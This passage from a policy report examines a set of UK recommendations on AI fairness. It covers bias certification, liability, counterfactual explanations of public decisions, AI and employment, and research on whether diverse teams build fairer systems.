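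One of those drafts, ISO/IEC 42001, came out in December 2023, and companies can now get certified to it. But it covers how an organisation manages its AI, and a well-managed company can still sell a biased product. Britain has no official certificate for the fairness of an AI system.

The government also paid for practical tests. *The Fairness Innovation Challenge* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, describes four projects that shared over £465,000. One team gave language models sets of CVs that were identical except for the applicant's name, and asked them to rank the candidates 200 times for each job. One model tended to favour women for a human resources post and men for a senior software engineering post. A single fairness certificate for that model would mean little, because its bias changed with the job.

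The Open University examined software that predicts which students need help. It chose two measures of fairness and found that bias by gender and disability varied between modules. Researchers at King's College London found that a model for predicting cardiac arrest worked worse for patients with short medical records. DSIT concludes that all four projects found some bias, but this overstates the result of the fourth. That project tested software for judging the tone of financial news and found no significant gap between texts about richer and poorer regions, though the software's judgements were inconsistent in other ways.

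DSIT describes two further difficulties for anyone running a certificate. Testing for bias usually requires data on characteristics such as race and disability, which many companies don't hold. Some remedies, such as reweighting the data to favour a disadvantaged group, might also count as positive discrimination, which British law mostly forbids, so a company could in theory break equality law while earning its certificate.

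Two objections to medicines-style approval, the burden on small companies and the poor fit with general-purpose models, also apply to certificates. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper from RAi UK, the national programme on responsible AI, raises both and adds that assessments can turn into box-ticking.

### Reduced liability

The sixth recommendation does not specify which liability it would reduce, or by how much. These details matter to anyone a certified system has harmed. Suppose the bank in the example holds a certificate for equal error rates, and a woman in group B sues because the bank refuses her group far more often. Full immunity would end her case, even though the certificate does not cover refusal rates.

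Under a milder version, the court would presume that a certified company had acted properly unless the claimant proved otherwise. In a British discrimination case, once a claimant shows facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to disprove it. A presumption for certificate holders would remove that protection, and the claimant would need evidence about software that only the company can inspect.

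There is still a case for offering companies protection from lawsuits as an incentive. A voluntary certificate costs money, so companies need a reason to apply. People rarely sue over a biased algorithm because they rarely find out about it, so a test that prevented thousands of unfair refusals could do more good than a right to compensation that hardly anyone uses. But if lawsuits are rare, protection from them is not worth much to companies either. The incentive is strongest where claimants have a real chance of winning, and those claimants also lose the most from it.

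A discount on fines would avoid most of this. The GDPR already does roughly the same for data protection certificates. A regulator may take a certificate into account when setting a fine, but the company remains fully responsible for obeying the law. Under a similar rule for AI, the company would still have a reason to get tested, and the rejected borrower would keep her claim.

California considered a bargain close to the network's, but for safety rather than fairness. In March 2025, a bill offered developers civil immunity for harm caused by AI that an approved private body had certified, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). By May, the bill instead offered a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The Reason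 Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* welcomed the plan as a way to manage risk without heavy-handed regulation, but urged caution about who would certify the AI.

The protection was gone from the version that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) analysed in July 2026. That version was about standards for AI auditors, and it said that publishing a standard did not mean the state endorsed any system. Technology trade associations opposed it, though perhaps for other reasons. The bill passed the Assembly by 67 votes to 6 and the Senate by 39 to 0, as LegiScan's *CA SB813* records, and became law on 9 September. The final text, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises, gives a state agency until January 2028 to act on choosing and regulating independent verification organisations. California therefore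 kept the idea of independent assessors, but it is too early to know how many developers will volunteer without the protection as a reward.

### Explaining a public decision

Recommendation 5 applies to public bodies that use AI "for particular purposes", but it does not list those purposes. These bodies would have to tell citizens that a machine made the decision, explain how it did so, and say what would need to change for a different result. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) had recently set out the idea behind the last requirement, known as a counterfactual explanation. In the paper's example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000, and that it would have agreed if her income had been £45,000.

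An explanation like this can help a person understand a decision, contest it, or get a better result next time. It does not require anyone to describe the inside of the software, which may contain millions of variables and which the owner may want to keep secret. An ideal counterfactual changes as little as possible about the person's situation. Wachter and colleagues recognise that the smallest change is not always the most useful, since some facts are beyond a person's control, so they suggest offering several counterfactuals.

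Suppose a council scores applicants for housing. It gives 2 points for each month on the waiting list and 10 for each dependant, and it offers a home at 60 points. A woman who has waited 15 months and has two dependants scores 50 (30 + 20). The council could tell her that she needs five more months or one more dependant to be offered a home.

This lets her plan for five months, and if she actually has three dependants, she can see that the council has made a mistake and challenge it. The advice holds only if nothing else changes. If one of her children grows up and stops counting as a dependant during those five months, she will have 50 points again on the new date.

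She learns much less from it about whether the rule is just. It gives no reason why a dependant should count for as much as five months of waiting, so that a single person needs 30 months to reach the threshold and a parent of three needs only 15. A disabled applicant gets no points for living in a flat with stairs she cannot climb, and "wait longer" will be a correct explanation of every refusal she receives. To find the problem, someone would have to read the whole rule or compare results across many applicants. The second part of the recommendation, on how the decision is reached, could reveal a simple points rule like this one but would be much harder to satisfy for a system with millions of variables.

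### UK rules on automated decisions

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is the nearest UK equivalent to the first two parts. Government departments and some other public bodies must publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with the public directly. Each record has a short plain description and then technical detail. The government made this compulsory in 2024 through policy, not law. Compliance was slow, and the Commons Public Accounts Committee found only 33 records in January 2025, though more have appeared since. Even a perfect register would only inform the public in general, so a person refused a benefit would have to know to look there.

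Data protection law does give individuals rights. Before the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations could make significant decisions by machine alone only in certain cases, such as when the person had consented. The Act's rules, in force since February 2026, allow most of these decisions but keep stricter limits on those involving sensitive data such as health records. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. People can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Act does not expressly require a counterfactual.

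These rights apply only where no human is meaningfully involved in the decision. The network's wording has a similar weakness, because it refers to decisions "made by machines", and a department can nearly always point to an official who approved the result. Wachter and colleagues wanted explanations whether or not a human took part.

Lord Clement-Jones, who spoke at the network's launch, tried to go further with a private member's bill in 2024. His Public Authority Algorithmic and Automated Decision-Making Systems Bill would have covered even systems that only support an official's decision. It would have required by law transparency records, impact assessments and explanations for the people affected. The Lords debated it that December, but it did not become law.

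The EU's AI Act contains a right that is closer to recommendation 5. People seriously affected by a decision that relied on a high-risk system can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, even if a human was involved. This right will probably have little practical effect before the high-risk rules apply in December 2027. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about a mobile phone company that refused an Austrian a contract after an automated credit check. It held that the GDPR entitles people to an intelligible explanation of how such a system used their data, and suggested that showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough. British courts may take account of this ruling but do not have to follow it.

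### Bias in benefit fraud checks

The Department for Work and Pensions uses a machine-learning model to look for fraud in applications for universal credit advances, which are loans for people waiting for their first benefit payment. In December 2024 the Guardian reported on an internal analysis from that February, which the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained through a freedom of information request. The model wrongly picked out people from some groups more often than others, with disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality. The department replied that a human always made the final decision.

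If the official really does consider each case, the rules on purely automated decisions don't cover the model. Recommendation 5 might not have covered it either, unless "decisions" included the choice of whom to investigate. A counterfactual would also have been awkward to provide, since telling claimants what would have avoided suspicion also tells fraudsters how to avoid it.

An individual explanation would not have exposed the bias in any case. A claimant who learned why the model had flagged her would still not have known how often it wrongly flagged people of other ages or nationalities. The department found the disparities by comparing groups, as an auditor would. It had not run the same comparison for race or sex, so its analysis could not show whether the model was biased against women.

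## Diversity, jobs and skills

The network's last four recommendations deal with workers who may lose their jobs to AI and people who might build it. Employers would have to publish AI's effect on their staff and offer retraining (recommendation 7). They would also have to pay into a digital skills fund for anyone they could not redeploy (recommendation 8). A skills audit (recommendation 9) would then shape an education programme that covers data ethics and is designed to attract more women (recommendation 10).

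Suppose a supermarket automates its tills and no longer needs 40 cashiers. It would publish that number and offer training to all 40. If it could find new jobs for only 25 of them, it would pay into the fund for the other 15. The wording in Best Practice AI's account suggests this money would help those 15 in particular, but the account gives no rate for the contribution.

### Job losses, forecast and actual

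Digital Jersey's account of the network's 2018 conference cites a prediction that automation might put 800 million workers, more than a fifth of the global labour force, out of a job within a decade. Women seemed especially exposed because they held many of the low-skilled jobs at risk and, as Catherine Colebrook warned at the conference, might be less likely to retrain. Recommendation 7 suits this problem fairly well because it would require employers to bring training to their employees. It would help less if the reason women retrain less often is that courses clash with childcare.

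The decade is not quite over, but recent American data show nothing on that scale. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, analysed payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026 and found no evidence of widespread job losses. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in occupations exposed to AI was 19% lower than it would have been had it kept pace with less exposed occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

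The 19% is a relative figure. If young people's employment in less exposed jobs had grown from 100 to 110, for example, a 19% gap would put their employment in exposed jobs at about 89. The figure doesn't prove that AI caused the gap. Economists at Google attributed it to interest rates, according to Fortune (2026). SIEPR, a Stanford policy institute, reports that other researchers found similar effects on young workers' hiring in the US and the UK, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so it can hardly explain a fall that started earlier. But the American gap has kept widening since August 2025, which is harder to explain by a rise in interest rates several years before.

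French evidence is more tentative. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), describes an apparent slowdown in the employment of young workers. It concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and companies' use of AI remains modest. It says the first redundancies attributable to AI were mainly in finance and IT. These are not the low-skilled jobs that people worried about in 2018. The 19% figure covers young men and women together, so it cannot show whether Colebrook was right about women.

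Employers' expectations are mixed. Genre and Parpais of the Banque de France describe an early 2026 survey of some 7,000 French firms, which expected AI to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. But in a euro-area survey, Banque de France (2026) found that manufacturing and service firms that used AI more intensively tended to expect faster employment growth. Both could be true, since a growing company may have more money for AI and new staff, and may take business from competitors that then cut jobs.

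### Deciding which jobs AI took

Recommendations 7 and 8 both require a company to know which jobs it has lost to AI. Suppose a call centre employs 100 people and installs a chatbot that handles 30% of its calls. In the same year, the company loses customers and calls fall by 20%, so it now needs 56 people (100 × 0.7 × 0.8). If the company counts the effect of the chatbot first, it attributes 30 lost jobs to AI. If it counts the lost customers first, it attributes 24 (30% of the remaining 80). Both methods are reasonable, but a company that had to pay for each job lost to AI would choose the second.

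DG Trésor observes that companies sometimes use AI as cover for redundancies they make for other reasons. This may be because investors would rather hear that a company is adopting AI than that it is losing customers. A compulsory contribution for redundancies caused by AI would give companies a reason to attribute them to lost business instead.

The call centre could also avoid redundancies by not replacing people who leave. The 44 jobs would still disappear, but no employee would need retraining and the company would owe the fund nothing. Graduates who aren't hired as a result would have no employer to retrain them. This is a serious weakness in the two recommendations, because the American and British research that SIEPR describes suggests that AI may be reducing the hiring of young people.

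The duty to publish is easier to fix than the fund. Companies could report how many people they employ and hire in each age group, along with the tasks they have automated, and researchers could estimate the cause by comparing companies. For the fund, the government could charge large employers regardless of why they cut jobs. Britain's apprenticeship levy, introduced in 2017, took 0.5% of an employer's pay bill above £3 million. A similar levy would avoid arguments about causes, but a company that replaced half its staff with software would pay less because its pay bill would shrink.

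Some companies may retrain their staff without being compelled to. The Global City (2026) estimates, in policy recommendations from a City of London taskforce, that retraining an employee instead of "firing and hiring" saves £49,025 on average. That may well hold for a bank with too many administrators and too few data analysts. But a company that needs fewer people saves nothing by retraining workers it will not keep, and recommendation 8 would matter most to those workers.

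### Skills for a changing technology

The City taskforce also wants a dashboard that identifies the occupations and sectors most exposed to disruption. This resembles the network's skills audit, but a dashboard is easier to keep up to date. A single audit in 2019 could not have kept up with later changes. ChatGPT was released three years later, and by 2026 BCS was telling the government that AI literacy was becoming a basic requirement across the workforce, including for non-specialists.

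WiredGov's *Greater diversity of AI MSc students holds the key* reports that in June 2019 the government announced £13.5 million for degree and Master's conversion courses and scholarships in data science and AI. The funding would let up to 2,500 people retrain, and one of its aims was greater diversity. These courses could help a history graduate move into AI, but a Master's degree would be of little use to a redundant cashier who had never been to university.

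### Three arguments for diversity

People give at least three reasons for wanting more women in AI. Technology offers good jobs, and women should have equal access to them. The people who build AI make decisions that affect everyone, and women should have a fair share in those decisions. Mixed teams may also build less biased systems. The first two reasons would still hold if mixed teams turned out not to reduce bias.

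Britain is still far from giving women equal access to technology jobs. The Women in Tech Taskforce, which the government set up in December 2025, cites 2023 data in which women and non-binary people made up 29% of technology employees and 21% of those in senior roles. The first figure is higher than the BCS estimate of barely a fifth, probably because it comes from employers that had signed a diversity charter. Girls do better than boys in GCSE computer science but make up only one in five A-level entrants in the subject. IMD's *Closing the AI Gender Gap* reports that women make up 22% of the AI workforce and hold 18% of research posts and 14% of executive roles, though these are not UK figures.

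These numbers, particularly the low share of women in senior roles, also support the argument about decisions. A junior programmer seldom decides whether her company sells software for sorting CVs. Bringing young women into technology, as recommendation 10 proposes, would therefore change who makes such decisions only if many of the women stayed long enough to be promoted.

### Do women build less biased systems?

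Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested the third argument with a field experiment in *Biased Programmers?* (2020). They asked about 400 machine-learning engineers, 29% of them women, to write programs that predicted people's maths ability from the kind of biographical details found on a job application. Most of the engineers were on a university bootcamp, and the rest were freelancers. Each program made predictions for 20,000 people whose real test scores the researchers knew, which produced 8.2 million predictions.

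The researchers randomly assigned the engineers to four groups. The first received biased training data, which left out some kinds of people, and the second received representative data. The third got the biased data and a reminder that algorithms can be biased. The fourth got the same as the third, plus a short guide to correcting for the missing people. The researchers also changed the gender on otherwise identical applications to see whether the predicted score changed.

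Biased data caused most of the bias in the predictions. Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that programs were less biased when written by women, by engineers from minorities, or by engineers who showed less unconscious bias in a psychological test about gender and careers. This counts against the idea that a company can solve the problem by hiring different programmers.

The experiment did find one benefit of mixing men and women. Two men's errors were more likely to be correlated, so averaging predictions across genders improved accuracy. Suppose two programs are each typically wrong by 10 points. If their errors are identical, averaging their predictions changes nothing, but if the errors are unrelated, the average is typically wrong by only about 7 points (10 ÷ √2). Averaging does not remove a bias that the programs share. If the data leads both to underrate women by 5 points, the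 average will too.

The results are also relevant to the data ethics content in recommendation 10. The reminder made programs more accurate, mainly by making their errors less variable rather than less biased. Engineers who understood the technical guide reduced bias, but most didn't follow it, and their programs were worse than those of engineers who got only the reminder. A short ethics module may therefore do little unless it teaches methods that students can use.

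### What teams might notice

A good objection to this experiment is that the engineers were given their task and data. In a company, a team decides what to predict, which data to use and what to test before release. Women and men might make similar errors when they write code but notice different problems when they discuss a design.

Bartoletti and Xenidis (2023), in *Study on the impact of artificial intelligence systems*, describe Quick, Draw!, a Google game that learned to recognise people's sketches. Five men developed it, and they and the early users drew men's trainers when asked for a shoe, so the game did not recognise high heels. The immediate fault was in the data, as in Cowgill's experiment, but a woman on the team might have drawn a different shoe. Testing the game on a wider range of drawings could also have revealed the fault.

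In *Team Diversity Promotes Software Fairness*, Magalhães, de Souza Santos and colleagues (2026) studied this earlier stage of design. They asked 27 pairs of software students to rate the priority of 24 possible features for an AI loan system. Eight features promoted fairness, eight threatened it and eight were neutral. One feature that threatened fairness would flag applicants from poor neighbourhoods for extra scrutiny. In 13 of the pairs, at least one student identified as LGBTQ+.

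| Average per pair | LGBTQ-diverse pairs | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Threatening features rejected | 5.23 of 8 | 4.29 of 8 |
| Fair features given top priority | 1.69 of 8 | 2.21 of 8 |
| Clear mistakes, such as giving a threatening feature top priority | 2.15 | 2.29 |

The diverse pairs were better at rejecting harmful features and worse at promoting fair ones. The paper's title overstates these results. The sample was too small for statistical tests, and the researchers chose to compare pairs by sexual orientation after the task, because this split them into groups of similar size. The result cannot show that adding women to a team has the same effect.

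Other recent studies report what practitioners believe. De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes (2026), in *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development*, interviewed 25 professionals from four AI teams at a company operating in Brazil and Portugal, and concluded that varied perspectives helped teams identify bias. *Bias Smells in AI Software Development* (2026), a case study of practitioners, counts a team of people with similar backgrounds as a warning sign. Practitioners know their own work, but neither study compares the bias in finished systems built by mixed and uniform teams, which would be the best test of the network's claim.

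A mixed team also needs to listen to its members. *AI and Gender* (Collett and Dillon, 2019) describes a more diverse workforce as vital for fair technology but warns against relying on numbers alone. The only woman on a team of ten engineers may spot a problem but decide that raising it isn't worth the trouble.

The network's plan does not depend on this argument. It makes the diversity drive part of an education programme and also calls for audits and impact assessments that would apply no matter who built the system.

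### From encouragement to quotas

Recommendation 10 would "encourage" women into technology. Bartoletti went much further in a 2023 study for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries. She and the legal scholar Raphaële Xenidis advised governments to consider making some forms of positive action legally binding. Their options included quotas for women in science and technology degrees and a requirement that women fill at least half of the highest-level posts in technology. In Britain, employers can favour a woman over an equally qualified man in some circumstances, but a fixed quota for jobs would need a change in the law.

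Bartoletti and Xenidis also suggested that governments could buy AI only from suppliers with diverse teams. This would give companies a strong reason to hire more women, which would address the concern about access. It would be a weaker check on bias than asking for the system's error rates by group, and a start-up with three employees would struggle to meet the requirement.

The 2023 study also changed the network's approach to liability. In 2019 the network proposed reduced liability for certified companies. The study instead proposes that courts could presume an algorithm was biased unless the company had taken adequate precautions, such as an impact assessment or certification. A company that had not taken them would have to prove that its system complied with discrimination law.

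The study is also more sceptical of technical remedies. Bartoletti and Xenidis call for debunking "solutionist narratives of debiasing", and point out that auditors often lack both agreed standards and data on protected groups. They also encourage collective bargaining over digital technology at work. A union could question an employer's explanation for job losses, which would help with the problem of attribution in recommendation 7.

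### The Women in Tech Taskforce

British ministers have preferred encouragement to quotas. When an MP asked in July 2026 whether companies should have quotas for women, Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, replied that the best way to get change was to show the results women achieve, according to Westminster Brief's *Women in Tech Taskforce* (2026). Kendall had launched the Women in Tech Taskforce in December 2025 to achieve gender parity in UK technology. It advises the government and cannot compel companies to act. After Kendall left the post, Vicky Foxcroft, a culture minister, became co-chair with Anne-Marie Imafidon, the founder of Stemettes. The UK government's *Women in Tech Taskforce* page lists Sue Daley of techUK, who spoke at the launch of the network's report, as a member.

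The Taskforce's call for evidence drew 570 responses in spring 2026, 95% of them from women. Of the respondents, 74% thought a better workplace culture would help women enter, stay and progress, and 80% considered action at school the most effective. People chose whether to respond, so the percentages do not represent the whole industry. In her foreword, Kendall blames the bias of recruitment tools on the people who build them. The research she cites measured how language models treated CVs, so it could not show that a different workforce would have built fairer models.

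The Taskforce is still preparing its policy recommendations. It started with retention and promotion and planned to turn to education later in 2026, according to Parallel Parliament's *Education*. Starting with retention makes sense if women who leave are the quickest to win back. Kendall put the annual cost of women leaving or changing jobs at around £3.5 billion.

Some training has already begun. Telecompaper's *Lancaster University support TechFirst Women's Programme* describes a government scheme to help 300 women into paid technology jobs by March 2027. In July, Kendall also announced a programme for girls aged 12 and 13. Most of these girls will not look for a full-time job until the 2030s, but respondents to the call for evidence said entry-level roles were already declining or changing.
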